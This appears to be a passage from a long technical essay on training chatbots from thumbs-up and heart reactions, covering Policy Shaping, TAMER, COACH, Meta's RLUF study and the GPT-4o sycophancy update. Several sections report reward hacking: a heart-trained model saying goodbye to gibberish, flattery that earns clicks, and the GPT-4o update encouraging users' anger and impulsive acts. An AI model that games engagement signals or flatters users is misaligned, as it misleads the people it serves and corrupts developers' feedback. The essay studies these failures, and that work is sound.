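"Right" can mean that a reply is acceptable or that no other reply is better. Griffith and colleagues have a version of their algorithm for each meaning. The version in the formula above allows several actions to be right. The other, used in their experiments, assumes that only one action is right, so a positive label for one action is evidence against the others being right.

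Looking for a single best action can hurt learning when several would work. Cederborg and colleagues compared their volunteers with a simulated teacher that knew one winning way to play Pac-Man and marked most departures from it as wrong. On the harder board, the program averaged 372 points with the simulated teacher's labels and 413 with the volunteers' unguided labels. The volunteers' labels probably worked better because the volunteers approved of other ways to win. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) applies the same idea to corrections in robotics. It treats a correction as evidence about a set of acceptable actions and trains the robot to choose from that set.

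If users approve of anything good enough, their labels stop improving the model once all its replies are acceptable. Suppose users approve of any reply with a quality above 4. They like B and C but not A, and the later version gives C twice as often as B. Fine-tuning on liked replies removes A and raises the average quality from 7.1 to about 7.7. Further rounds change nothing, because users like every reply the model now gives.

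Something similar may have happened in Kongsilp's shop. In the runs judged by the true outcome, the model trained on every attempt that scored at least half marks for matching the user's request. The share of test tasks on which it completed a purchase rose from 19% to 99%, but the average score of those purchases fell from 67 to 63 out of 100. The low threshold may explain why the purchases didn't improve, as may the small model's limited ability.

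Cederborg and colleagues' program could work with generous labels because it also learned from the game's score, which distinguishes an acceptable move from the best one. A developer who has only clicks must get that information from the users. If users judge by expectation, they will supply some of it by becoming harder to please as the model improves. But then an early thumbs-up means "acceptable for this model" and a later thumbs-down means "it can do better", so a developer who pools them is combining judgments made by different standards.

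### When labels stay true

Reading a thumbs-up as a label works best for tasks that either succeed or fail. Suppose a spreadsheet formula has a quality of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gets 30% of formulas right has an average quality of 0.3, so a working formula has an advantage of +0.7 and a broken one −0.3. If the model improves to 90%, the advantages become +0.1 and −0.9. The signs stay the same because no formula has an in-between quality that the rising average could pass. Even users who judge entirely by expectation will label these replies correctly, although they may stop praising formulas that work.

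Labels based on a fixed test of success also kept working for a long time in the shop experiments. In a year-long run judged by the true outcome, the model's score rose from 15 to 64 in two weeks and then stayed between 55 and 64. The test did not change, even though the model had become much better. Kongsilp did only one such run.

The user must also be able to see whether the task succeeded. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, the model handled customer-service requests to change bookings or orders, and the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded the changes. Many thanked the model for work it had not done. The judge classified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Some of that decline may have had other causes, since models trained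 only on true successes fell to 13%.

Many chatbot requests have no clear test of success. A user may be able to test code by running it, but an explanation, a summary or a cover letter can be better or worse in many ways. These tasks get many middling replies, and their labels are the most likely to become outdated.

### Can a developer repair stale labels?

The obvious remedy is to discard old clicks when a new version of the model comes out. With only the recent clicks, Policy Shaping gives B a probability of 0.4%. Reducing the weight of old clicks can also be enough. If each old click counts half, D is 3 − 4 = −1 and the probability is 20%.

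Discarding the labels is wasteful, though, because those on A and C are still correct. In the example where the earlier version's labels were 80% accurate, a developer who threw them all away would lose four correct labels for every wrong one. Most chatbot replies get no click, so correct labels may be hard to replace. Kongsilp found that a stricter judge kept out nearly all failures but accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more when the true outcome was used. Four of the five runs with this judge did well for two weeks, then fell from scores of 53–60 to 9–22 by day 60. Having so few examples may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the question open because other runs with even fewer examples held their gains for two weeks.

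Some developers can replace old labels with new ones on demand. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure that pauses training every few hundred steps so that a stronger "expert" model can grade new replies from the model being trained. This keeps the grades current as the model's replies change. But a developer can't ask millions of users to click again every few hundred steps, and an expert model's grades don't show what users think.

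Another remedy is to estimate a separate C for each trainer. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends Policy Shaping in this way. In a simulation with eight trainers whose accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, this worked better than assuming a C of 0.8 for everyone. Even a trainer who is always wrong becomes useful once the program has estimated their C, because it can reverse their labels.

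A developer could give each version of the model its own C in the same way. With 0.6 for the earlier version and 0.8 for the later one, the odds that B is right are 1.5^6 × 4^(−4), or about 0.04. Any value below about 0.72 for the earlier version would make B more likely wrong than right. But the developer would have to know to choose such a value. If they checked a sample of the earlier labels against known answers, they might find the 80% accuracy calculated above and keep C at 0.8. The labels on B are much less accurate than that and the labels on A and C are more accurate, so no single value is right for all three. Griffith and colleagues recommend a slight overestimate when the true value is unknown, but that would make stale labels more harmful. At C = 0.9, the pooled probability for B rises from 94% to almost 99%.

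A developer who uses a classifier could add the model version to its inputs, so that it could learn that users liked replies such as B from the earlier version and disliked them from the later one. This would require many similar replies from both versions, because the counts in the example, 8 to 2 against 3 to 7, aren't conclusive on their own (p is about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts). With enough data, the classifier would predict a 30% chance that a current user gives B a thumbs-up. But that prediction would apply only to the current version, and the developer would need new clicks after the next release to find out whether users had changed their minds again.

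## Treating a thumbs-up as a reward

If clicks are rewards instead of labels, the amount of approval matters. When 60% of users would like one reply and 40% would like another, the model should give the more popular one. The developer usually fits a function that predicts how much approval a reply will get, then trains the model to maximize its replies' predicted approval.

### A robot that unlearned "stay"

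Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, an early program that works this way. A person watches TAMER act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict how much approval each action would earn, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. When the person gives feedback on an action, TAMER moves its prediction for that action towards the feedback:

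new prediction = old prediction + step size × (feedback − old prediction)

It changes nothing when the person is silent, since they may have stopped watching or may be satisfied.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER uses only the approval it predicts for its current action, not approval it might receive later, so it suits the one-step case. Those predictions don't have to be accurate as long as they rank the actions correctly.

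Knox and Stone thought that trainers would probably raise their standards as the program improved, so the same action would earn less approval over time. They had not tested this idea, but it led them to recommend learning methods that can adapt to changing feedback.

Following the changes can itself cause trouble, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a wheeled robot that used TAMER. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, and TAMER added these rewards up into one large reward. The trainer then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

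The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered the prediction for staying. Suppose TAMER predicted 10 for staying and 6 for driving forward, and the step size was 0.5. A reward of 1 changes the prediction for staying to 10 + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = 5.5. That is less than 6, so the robot drives forward. If the trainer had given no reward, the robot would have stayed.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed this case to expose the problem, so it isn't evidence that people naturally praise less over time. But feedback that follows the advantage would have the same effect. For example, a learner might store the latest score for each reply. Users of the earlier version score B at +1.7 and C at +5.7, so the learner gives C more and more often. As the average quality of its replies rises, C's score falls. Once the average passes 7.3, C scores less than the +1.7 stored for B, so the learner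 switches to B. Users now score B at −2.3 or lower, and the learner switches back to C. Live feedback corrects this mistake after one bad reply, but a developer who trains on stored clicks may not discover it until after the next release.

One thumbs-up can't be weaker than another, but a smaller share of users may click as they get used to a good reply. How much harm this does depends on how the developer treats missing ratings. TAMER ignores them, but a developer who counts every unrated reply as a zero would teach the model that the reply had become worse.

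### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from the public, counting unrated replies as zeros. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RLUF. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, known as a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers assembled a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. When tested on later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

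They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a user would come back. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Clicks therefore seem to carry some information about satisfaction. That fits treating a thumbs-up as a reward, but a user who clicks because a reply was better than expected may be just as likely to come back as one who applies a fixed standard.

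Han and colleagues also checked whether the reward model could predict the effect of a new release. Ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn Love reactions, answered the same 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions during live A/B tests. Even with only ten versions, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99.

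They then trained three more versions that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and a separate reward model measured each. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (comparison group) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
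| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model was trained on choices between pairs of replies, so only differences between its scores have a fixed meaning. The drop of 0.25 points implies that annotators would choose the most heart-seeking version's reply over the comparison version's about 44% of the time. Safety violations on a set of test prompts also rose from 11.4% to 12.7%.

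The goodbyes came from the training data. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye when the user had typed gibberish, then said it again on the next turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the comparison version.

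All of these results can be explained without assuming that users rate replies relative to their expectations. A user may heart a farewell as a way of saying goodbye back, and a model that maximises hearts will then say goodbye more often. Most of the other gains came from a more cheerful tone, especially in role-play and conversations about relationships. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and they expected it to be useful mainly for improving tone and style.

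### What the live tests leave open

The correlation of 0.95 might seem to show that hearts measure absolute quality. But a live test compares two versions at the same time, with users assigned to them at random. Both groups have been using the same chatbot and have seen the same advertising, so on average they start with the same expectation. In the formula for the click score, that expectation and the fixed standard affect both groups equally, which leaves:

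average score of new version − average score of old version = difference in average quality

This holds for any value of k. For example, suppose the company first tests the later version of the model against the earlier one. Months later, when users have got used to the later version, the company tests a newer version with an average quality of 8. The fixed standard is 6 throughout.

| Live test | k | Old version's score | New version's score | Gap |
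|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later (7.1) against earlier (3.3) | 0 | −2.7 | +1.1 | 3.8 |
| Later (7.1) against earlier (3.3) | 1 | 0 | +3.8 | 3.8 |
| Newer (8) against later (7.1) | 0 | +1.1 | +2.0 | 0.9 |
| Newer (8) against later (7.1) | 1 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

A reward model that measured quality perfectly would predict these gaps equally well whether users ignored their expectations (k = 0) or judged replies only against them (k = 1). The old version's score would rise from one test to the next in the first case and stay at zero in the second. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their graph of the live results, so readers can't check whether that score rose.

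They are also not entirely consistent about what they measured. They refer to percentage changes in the details of the evaluation, but to the live reaction rate itself in the summary. If they used the rates, and the ten tests were far enough apart for users to adjust in between, the correlation would be some evidence against k = 1. In the example, the newest version has the highest quality, yet at k = 1 it scores lower in its test than the previous version did in the earlier test.

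The cancellation also requires the test to end before users adjust. In a long test, people with the better version would come to expect more, and at k = 1 its lead would gradually disappear. Han and colleagues do not say how long their tests ran. The 28% rise in hearts could shrink once users got used to a cheerful chatbot, or last as long as people enjoyed the tone.

### How pooled scores can reverse a ranking

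A reward model can still learn well from relative ratings. In another experiment, Han and colleagues took a public collection of paired replies in which people had marked the one they preferred. They kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 otherwise. These labels are relative, because a good reply gets a 0 if its partner was better. A reward model trained on them was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply in new pairs than one trained on complete pairs. With enough examples, differences in the quality of the partners largely averaged out.

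They don't average out when the standard rises with each version of the model. Suppose the later version occasionally gives a reply D, of quality 8. At k = 1, users of the later version score D at 8 − 7.1 = +0.9, while users of the earlier version scored B, of quality 5, at +1.7. A reward model trained on both sets of scores, without a record of which version wrote each reply, will rank B above D. Training the language model to maximise that reward would then favour the worse reply.

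The same can happen with clicks. If users click thumbs-up only when the score is above 1.5, users of the earlier version give B a thumbs-up and users of the later version give D no click.

How easily a ranking reverses depends on k. In general, D's score minus B's is:

(8 − 5) − k × (7.1 − 3.3) = 3 − 3.8k

B scores higher only if k is above about 0.79. At k = 0.5, expectations shift the scores by 1.9 points, so only replies less than 1.9 points apart in quality can switch order. A modest k would therefore preserve the order of replies that differ a lot in quality and scramble the order of those that differ a little. As a model improves, the differences it still has to learn are often small.

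The ranking also depends on how much of the data comes from each version. Users of the later version also see replies like B, and at k = 1 they score them −2.1. If both versions contribute the same number of rated replies, 40% of the scores for B come from the earlier version, and B's average is about −0.6, below D's +0.9. B stays ahead of D only if the earlier version supplies more than 5.6 times as many rated replies as the later one. This could easily happen a few weeks after a release, when a developer has a year of clicks from the earlier version and a few weeks of clicks from the later one.

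In *CharacterFlywheel*, developers at Meta trained a reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of replies up to September 2024. The model agreed with the annotators 61% of the time on that month's conversations, but only 50–51% on the next three batches, which is no better than chance. Rising expectations are an unlikely cause, since annotators saw both replies at once and would have held both to the same expectation. The developers attribute the drop to a change in the kind of conversation, so a reward model can evidently become less accurate even when its raters' standards stay the same.

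Adding the newer batches to the training data raised accuracy to between 63% and 67% on all four, with no loss on the oldest. If the batches had contradicted one another, accuracy on the old data would probably have fallen as accuracy on the new data rose. The developers credit their annotation guidelines, which they kept almost unchanged. Chat users have no guidelines, so their pooled clicks may be less consistent.

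### Why a long-run click rate can't rank models

A developer could avoid pooling by waiting until users are accustomed to each version, then comparing the average scores. By that time, the users' expectation equals the version's average quality, V, and the formula gives:

average score = V − [k × V + (1 − k) × fixed standard] = (1 − k) × (V − fixed standard)

At k = 1, the average score is zero for every version. A company whose users judged this way could win every live test, release a better model each time, and still see its average score return to zero after each release. Cobot's average reward also fell as it learned, although that may be because users' tastes changed or because satisfied users gave less feedback.

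At lower values of k, the average still ranks the versions correctly but understates the difference. With k = 0.5 and a fixed standard of 6, the earlier version averages −1.35 and the later one +0.55. The gap is 1.9 points, half the true difference in quality.

Developers count clicks rather than scores, which can make the problem worse. Suppose one model alternates between replies of quality 4 and quality 9, while another always gives replies of quality 8. Users know each model's average, judge replies only against it, and click only when a reply is more than 2 points above or below it. The first model gets a thumbs-up for every 9 and a thumbs-down for every 4, while the second gets no clicks, even though its average is higher.

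| Model | Average quality | Surprise | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 4 and 9 | 6.5 | −2.5 or +2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives 8 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the developer counts only thumbs-up, the uneven model wins easily, although its average quality is 1.5 points lower. If the developer also subtracts thumbs-down, the two models tie. Hearts have no negative counterpart to subtract, so a developer who compared models by their long-run rate of hearts would reward the uneven one.

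This can happen even when users judge only partly by expectation. With a fixed standard of 5, the steady model's replies score 3 − 3k, which is above 2 only if k is below a third. At any higher value of k, the steady model gets no thumbs-up, while the uneven model still gets one on half its replies.

A live test might not reveal the mistake. If the company's users are used to the uneven model, they expect a quality of 6.5. The steady model's replies, all of quality 8, beat that by only 1.5 points, which is too little to prompt a click. Nobody in the new group gives a thumbs-up, while the old model still gets one on every second reply. If a surprise of 1 point were enough, the steady model would get a thumbs-up on every reply at first and none once users had adjusted. The cancellation in live tests applies to average scores, and clicks follow it only roughly because they leave out everything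 below the threshold.

These examples assume sharp thresholds and users who know a model's exact average. Results from real clicks would be less clear-cut, and no published data show a chatbot getting more thumbs-ups by being inconsistent.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

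OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's eagerness to please. A new signal can weaken the others even if the developer doesn't change their weights. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to 54% when Meta added the hearts with a weight of 0.3.

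Before release, routine evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please), and it released the update because of the users' response.

Users' liking for agreement could have made the A/B test misleading even if they had no expectations. OpenAI observes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. At k = 0, a user who enjoys being told they are right will think a flattering reply is better and give it a thumbs-up every time.

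*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This description would fit a pleasant surprise that wears off, but also flattery that becomes tiresome or bad advice whose consequences appear only later.

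The reversal also came too quickly for rising expectations to be a likely main cause. OpenAI had decided by the Sunday, two days after completing the release, that the model's behaviour was not good enough, and most users would have had little time to get used to it. The company has not published thumbs rates from before and after the release, so nobody outside it can tell whether the ratings became more negative or whether other kinds of feedback caused the alarm.

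### Why Meta's developers stopped short of maximising clicks

The developers of *CharacterFlywheel*, who build chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, concluded that models trained to predict clicks are unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning. In a small study, their thumbs-up model had largely agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices, and its scores had risen from version 7 to version 12. But they found four biases that a chatbot could exploit:

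- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and click when it gives the final answer. The click model therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. This encourages flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative clicks varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The click model can predict clicks by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply.
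- The click model relies too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest reply.

The bias towards final answers is the same problem that clarifying questions pose in the one-step case, and the bias towards endings matches the goodbyes in Meta's other experiment. Both biases concern when people click, and they would arise even if everyone judged replies by a fixed standard.

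Different expectations could partly explain why the ratios vary. For instance, people may expect more of an image generator than of a role-play partner and judge it more harshly. They may also click for different reasons in the two settings, or one feature may work better than the other. The developers report only that the ratios differ.

The last bias is the closest to a comparison with earlier replies, but it seems to be the opposite of a contrast effect. If users judged each reply against the ones before it, a satisfying start would make the next reply look worse. The click model apparently learned that satisfied users go on to click thumbs-up. That could be assimilation, where a good reply makes later ones look better, or some people could be more generous than others throughout a conversation.

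The developers' caution also came from the failure of version 12. On prompts from the public, the reward model based on annotators' choices scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. On prompts from internal testers, a similar reward model did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They describe a training reward that combines annotators' preferences with predictions of user behaviour, but do not say whether predicted clicks contributed to version 12, so the failure shows the risk of maximising a learned reward but not whether clicks increased that risk.

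They now aim to keep such win rates below 65%, and use the click models only to help choose among candidate replies for training. Moving in small steps limits the damage from a reward model that is unreliable far from its training data, but protects less against one trained on stale relative scores. If that model ranks B above D, even a small step towards a higher reward makes the chatbot slightly worse.

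## Treating a thumbs-up as an advantage

A developer can also treat clicks as advantages, without estimating how good each reply was. A thumbs-up then means that the model should give such replies more often than it does now, and a thumbs-down means less often. MacGlashan and colleagues followed their dog-training experiment with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a learning algorithm that uses feedback this way.

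### How COACH uses feedback

COACH is a policy-gradient method, which means that it changes the model's probabilities directly, in small steps. After the model gives reply y to prompt x and a person responds with feedback f, COACH adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) by:

change in parameters = α × f × ∇π(y | x) ÷ π(y | x)

The gradient, ∇π(y | x), is the direction that raises the probability of y fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(y | x) compensates for common replies getting more updates than rare ones.

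In the usual version of this update, a separate program called a critic estimates the advantage, and that estimate is used in place of f. COACH has no critic because the person estimates the advantage.

If the person's feedback equals the advantage, it follows three patterns that animal trainers use on purpose. In the example with three replies, praise for C fades as the model improves, and praise for B turns to blame. A bigger improvement also gets stronger praise. For the earlier version of the model, C gets more than three times as much praise as B.

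As praise faded, the TAMER robot unlearned staying near the ball, because the rewards were smaller than the ones it had learned to predict. COACH doesn't predict approval, so any positive feedback, however small, makes the action more likely.

### A robot trained by one of its designers

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer could use a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result.

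TAMER also learned the three simple behaviours, such as following a pink ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally sent a +4, which COACH spread over the whole sequence of actions. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

The trainer was a co-author of the paper and deliberately used fading and graded praise. The results therefore show that COACH can learn from someone who trains it as its designers intended, but they are poor evidence of how other people would train it. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that all trainers must estimate the robot's policy from its behaviour. This trainer also couldn't see the image features the robot was acting on.

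*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* presents Deep COACH, a version of COACH for neural networks. It learned tasks in Minecraft from screen pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. Trainers could only send +1 or −1, or stay silent, so their feedback was closer to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down than the feedback sent with the robot's controller.

Neither success shows that the trainers gave advantages. The convergence argument for COACH requires only that feedback equal, on average, the long-run value of the action minus a quantity that is the same for every action. That quantity can be zero, so the argument also applies to absolute ratings.

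### One algorithm for three kinds of feedback

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked whether a learner needs to know which kind of feedback it is getting. They analysed three kinds, which match the three readings of a click: the immediate reward, the advantage, and "policy feedback", which, like an optimality label, is 1 if the action is the one the trainer wants and 0 otherwise.

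They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two kinds, because it doesn't use discounting (counting later rewards for less than immediate ones). In their example, going left earns a total of about 14, most of it later, while going right earns about 10 at once. If a reward one step later is worth half as much, going right is better, but COACH counts later rewards in full and goes left.

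Their variant, E-COACH, includes the discount, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. As is usual for policy-gradient methods, the proof guarantees only that learning settles on a policy that small changes don't improve, which may not be the best one. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with each kind of feedback. TAMER did badly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages, though Shah and colleagues note that it did well with advantages in other experiments.

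The flaw in COACH doesn't matter for a single chat reply, because nothing comes later to discount, so the two algorithms make the same update. But the proofs assume that the feedback follows one of the three rules exactly, and the simulations used computed feedback, so neither is evidence of how real people respond.

### Why expectations cancel on fresh replies

COACH can learn from both absolute and relative ratings because of a standard result about baselines. Suppose a user's score for a reply is its quality minus b, where b is the expectation, the fixed standard or any mixture of the two. The contribution of b to the average update is −α × b times the following sum over all possible replies:

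sum of π(y | x) × ∇π(y | x) ÷ π(y | x) = sum of ∇π(y | x) = ∇(sum of π(y | x)) = ∇1 = 0

The first step cancels the two probabilities. The rest holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. A harsh user's ratings push down the probability of every reply the model gives, but the probabilities can't all fall together, so the extra harshness has no effect on average.

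The three replies show the same thing in numbers. Let the model store one number for each reply, called a preference, and compute the probabilities by raising e to each preference and dividing by the total. The average change in a reply's preference is then α times its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the earlier version, with α = 1, this gives:

| Reply | Probability | Score at k = 0 (fixed standard 6) | Score at k = 1 (expectation 3.3) | Average change, either way |
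|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −4 | −1.3 | −0.91 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | +1.7 | +0.34 |
| C | 0.1 | +3 | +5.7 | +0.57 |

Users who disagree about whether B deserves praise therefore train the model in the same direction. B gains either way, because even a score of −1 is above the average of −2.7. The result holds for any value of k, including the negative values that represent assimilation. It also holds if users are wrong about the model's average or differ from one another, as long as what they subtract is unrelated to which reply the model gives.

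A baseline does affect how much individual updates vary around their average. For the later version, the change in C's preference from one rating has a standard deviation of about 3.1 if users score raw quality and about 0.7 if they score the advantage. A developer would therefore need about 20 times as many raw scores as advantage scores to estimate the average change equally well. The policy-gradient update in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, subtracts an estimate of the value from the reward to reduce this variation. Users who rate replies against their expectations would do that subtraction for the developer. Users with a well-placed fixed standard would do just as well, since scores measured from 6 give a standard deviation of about 0.5.

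### Training on clicks from an earlier version

The cancellation happens only if the model draws its replies from the same probabilities that the update changes. Deep COACH departs from this by always taking its most probable action, because trainers find random behaviour hard to judge, and by storing feedback to train on again later.

The first departure makes the baseline matter. If the earlier version always gave A, a score of +2 would keep strengthening A, a score of −4 would weaken it, and a score of 0 would leave it unchanged. Chatbots usually draw their replies at random, so old feedback is the more serious problem for them.

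The standard remedy is importance weighting. The developer multiplies each old update by the reply's current probability divided by its probability when the model gave it. If the developer trained the later version on the earlier version's clicks, A would get a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.14, B would get 1.5 and C would get 6.

Exact weights make the old data count as if the current model had produced it, so a shared baseline cancels out again, even if it is outdated. *Off-OAB* (2024) describes the same property for older algorithms, where a baseline that depends only on the situation reduces noise without adding bias.

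Exact weights are rarely practical for text, however, because the weight for a whole reply is the product of the weights for its tokens. If retraining made each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the reply's weight would be about 145. If it made each 1% less likely, the weight would be about 0.007. With weights this far apart, a few replies would dominate the training. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, call this the curse of horizon and conclude that it makes full-reply weights impractical for language models.

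Developers can cap the weights or leave them out, but then the users' baseline affects what the model learns. The table shows the average changes in preference when the later version trains on scores from the earlier version's users.

| Weights | Users' standard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fixed at 6, or expectation of 3.3 | −0.51 | −0.63 | +1.14 |
| Capped at 1 | Fixed at 6 | −0.37 | −0.11 | +0.48 |
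| Capped at 1 | Expectation of 3.3 | −0.21 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| None | Fixed at 6 | −2.53 | +0.61 | +1.92 |
| None | Expectation of 3.3 | −0.91 | +0.34 | +0.57 |

With capped weights, scores based on a fixed standard correctly push B down, while scores based on the old expectation push B up slightly more than they push C up. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses this effect in a method that caps weights. When the data is fresh, a baseline changes only the noise, but with capped weights it also changes how far the model moves from the policy that produced the data.

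Without weights, both kinds of score raise B's preference when they should lower it. C's preference rises more, so B still becomes less likely, but by less than it should. Old data can therefore distort training even if users ignore their expectations.

Weighting also fails if the developer pools clicks from several versions and loses track of which version wrote each reply. Suppose each version supplies half of the rated replies and users judge replies only against what they expected. Seven eighths of the ratings for A then come from users of the earlier version, and six sevenths of the ratings for C come from users of the later one. On average, users have subtracted about 3.8 from A's quality and 6.6 from C's. Because the amount subtracted depends on the reply, it doesn't cancel, and weighting can't remove it because a weight only changes how much each score counts.

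A reward model trained on the pooled clicks has the same problem, even when it scores fresh replies.

### Expectations set by the reply itself

Fresh clicks can also be misleading if users form part of their standard while reading the reply. An opening promise of a complete solution may raise that standard, and an opening apology may lower it.

For example, suppose A apologises and leads users to expect a 1, B leads them to expect a 5, and C promises so much that they expect a 10. At k = 1, the scores are +1, 0 and −1. Training the earlier version on these scores changes the preferences by +0.28, −0.12 and −0.16, so the model learns to give A, the worst reply, more often because it promises little.

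A similar problem could arise over a whole conversation. If a weak first answer makes the second look impressive, and the developer gives the first answer some credit for the second's thumbs-up, training will favour weak first answers. This can't happen in the one-step case, since each reply gets credit only for its own rating.

### Replies that attract more ratings

A thumbs-based version of COACH would leave the model unchanged when a user doesn't click. That is harmless if every reply has the same chance of getting a rating, but otherwise the method needs a baseline again.

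Suppose a model gives two replies equally often, both of quality 7, but users rate one 20% of the time and the other 10%, perhaps because the first ends with a farewell. The replies are equally good, so training shouldn't change their probabilities. If users subtract a fixed standard of 6 from the quality, both replies score +1, and the one rated more often becomes more common. If users expect an 8 and subtract that instead, both score −1, and the same reply becomes rarer.

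Differences between prompts cause another imbalance. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) considers a model that is good at writing and bad at coding. Its thumbs-up data will be mostly writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly coding prompts. The method trains a classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up data, then reweights the thumbs-down data to match the thumbs-up data's mix of prompts. If coding made up 20% of the thumbs-up data and 80% of the thumbs-down data, each thumbs-down on a coding prompt would count a quarter as much as before.

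These weights depend only on the prompt, so they can't correct for a farewell that gets more ratings than another reply to the same message. They also don't account for the rater's standard, so a thumbs-down on a coding answer still counts as dislike even if the person gave it because they expected better.

### What one click leaves out

So far the scores have been numbers, but a thumb records only whether the score was above or below zero. That breaks the equivalence between absolute and relative ratings even on fresh replies. For the earlier version, with a thumbs-up counted as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the average changes are:

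| Reply | Thumbs at k = 0 (fixed standard 6) | Change | Thumbs at k = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Down | −0.14 | Down | −0.42 |
| B | Down | −0.04 | Up | +0.28 |
| C | Up | +0.18 | Up | +0.14 |

With a fixed standard, training lowers B's preference slightly, but B's probability still rises from 20% to about 21% because A's preference falls further. With relative thumbs, training raises B's preference twice as fast as C's, because both get the same thumbs-up but the model gives B twice as often. If users keep their expectations up to date, B will start getting thumbs-down once the model's average quality passes 5, and that will correct the problem. If users don't update their expectations, the problem may continue.

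Training on thumbs makes the model more likely to exceed the user's standard, but doesn't necessarily raise its average quality. Suppose a careful way of answering always gives a quality of 5, while a bold one gives 7 half the time and 0 the other half. If the user's standard is fixed at 6, the careful answers always get a thumbs-down and half of the bold ones get a thumbs-up. The model will learn to be bold, although that lowers its average quality from 5 to 3.5.

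Relative ratings would do better here. If the model is careful 90% of the time, its average is 4.85, so users at k = 1 would give every careful answer a thumbs-up. Which kind of rating gives the better training signal therefore depends on where the bar falls among the model's replies.

### KTO's reference point

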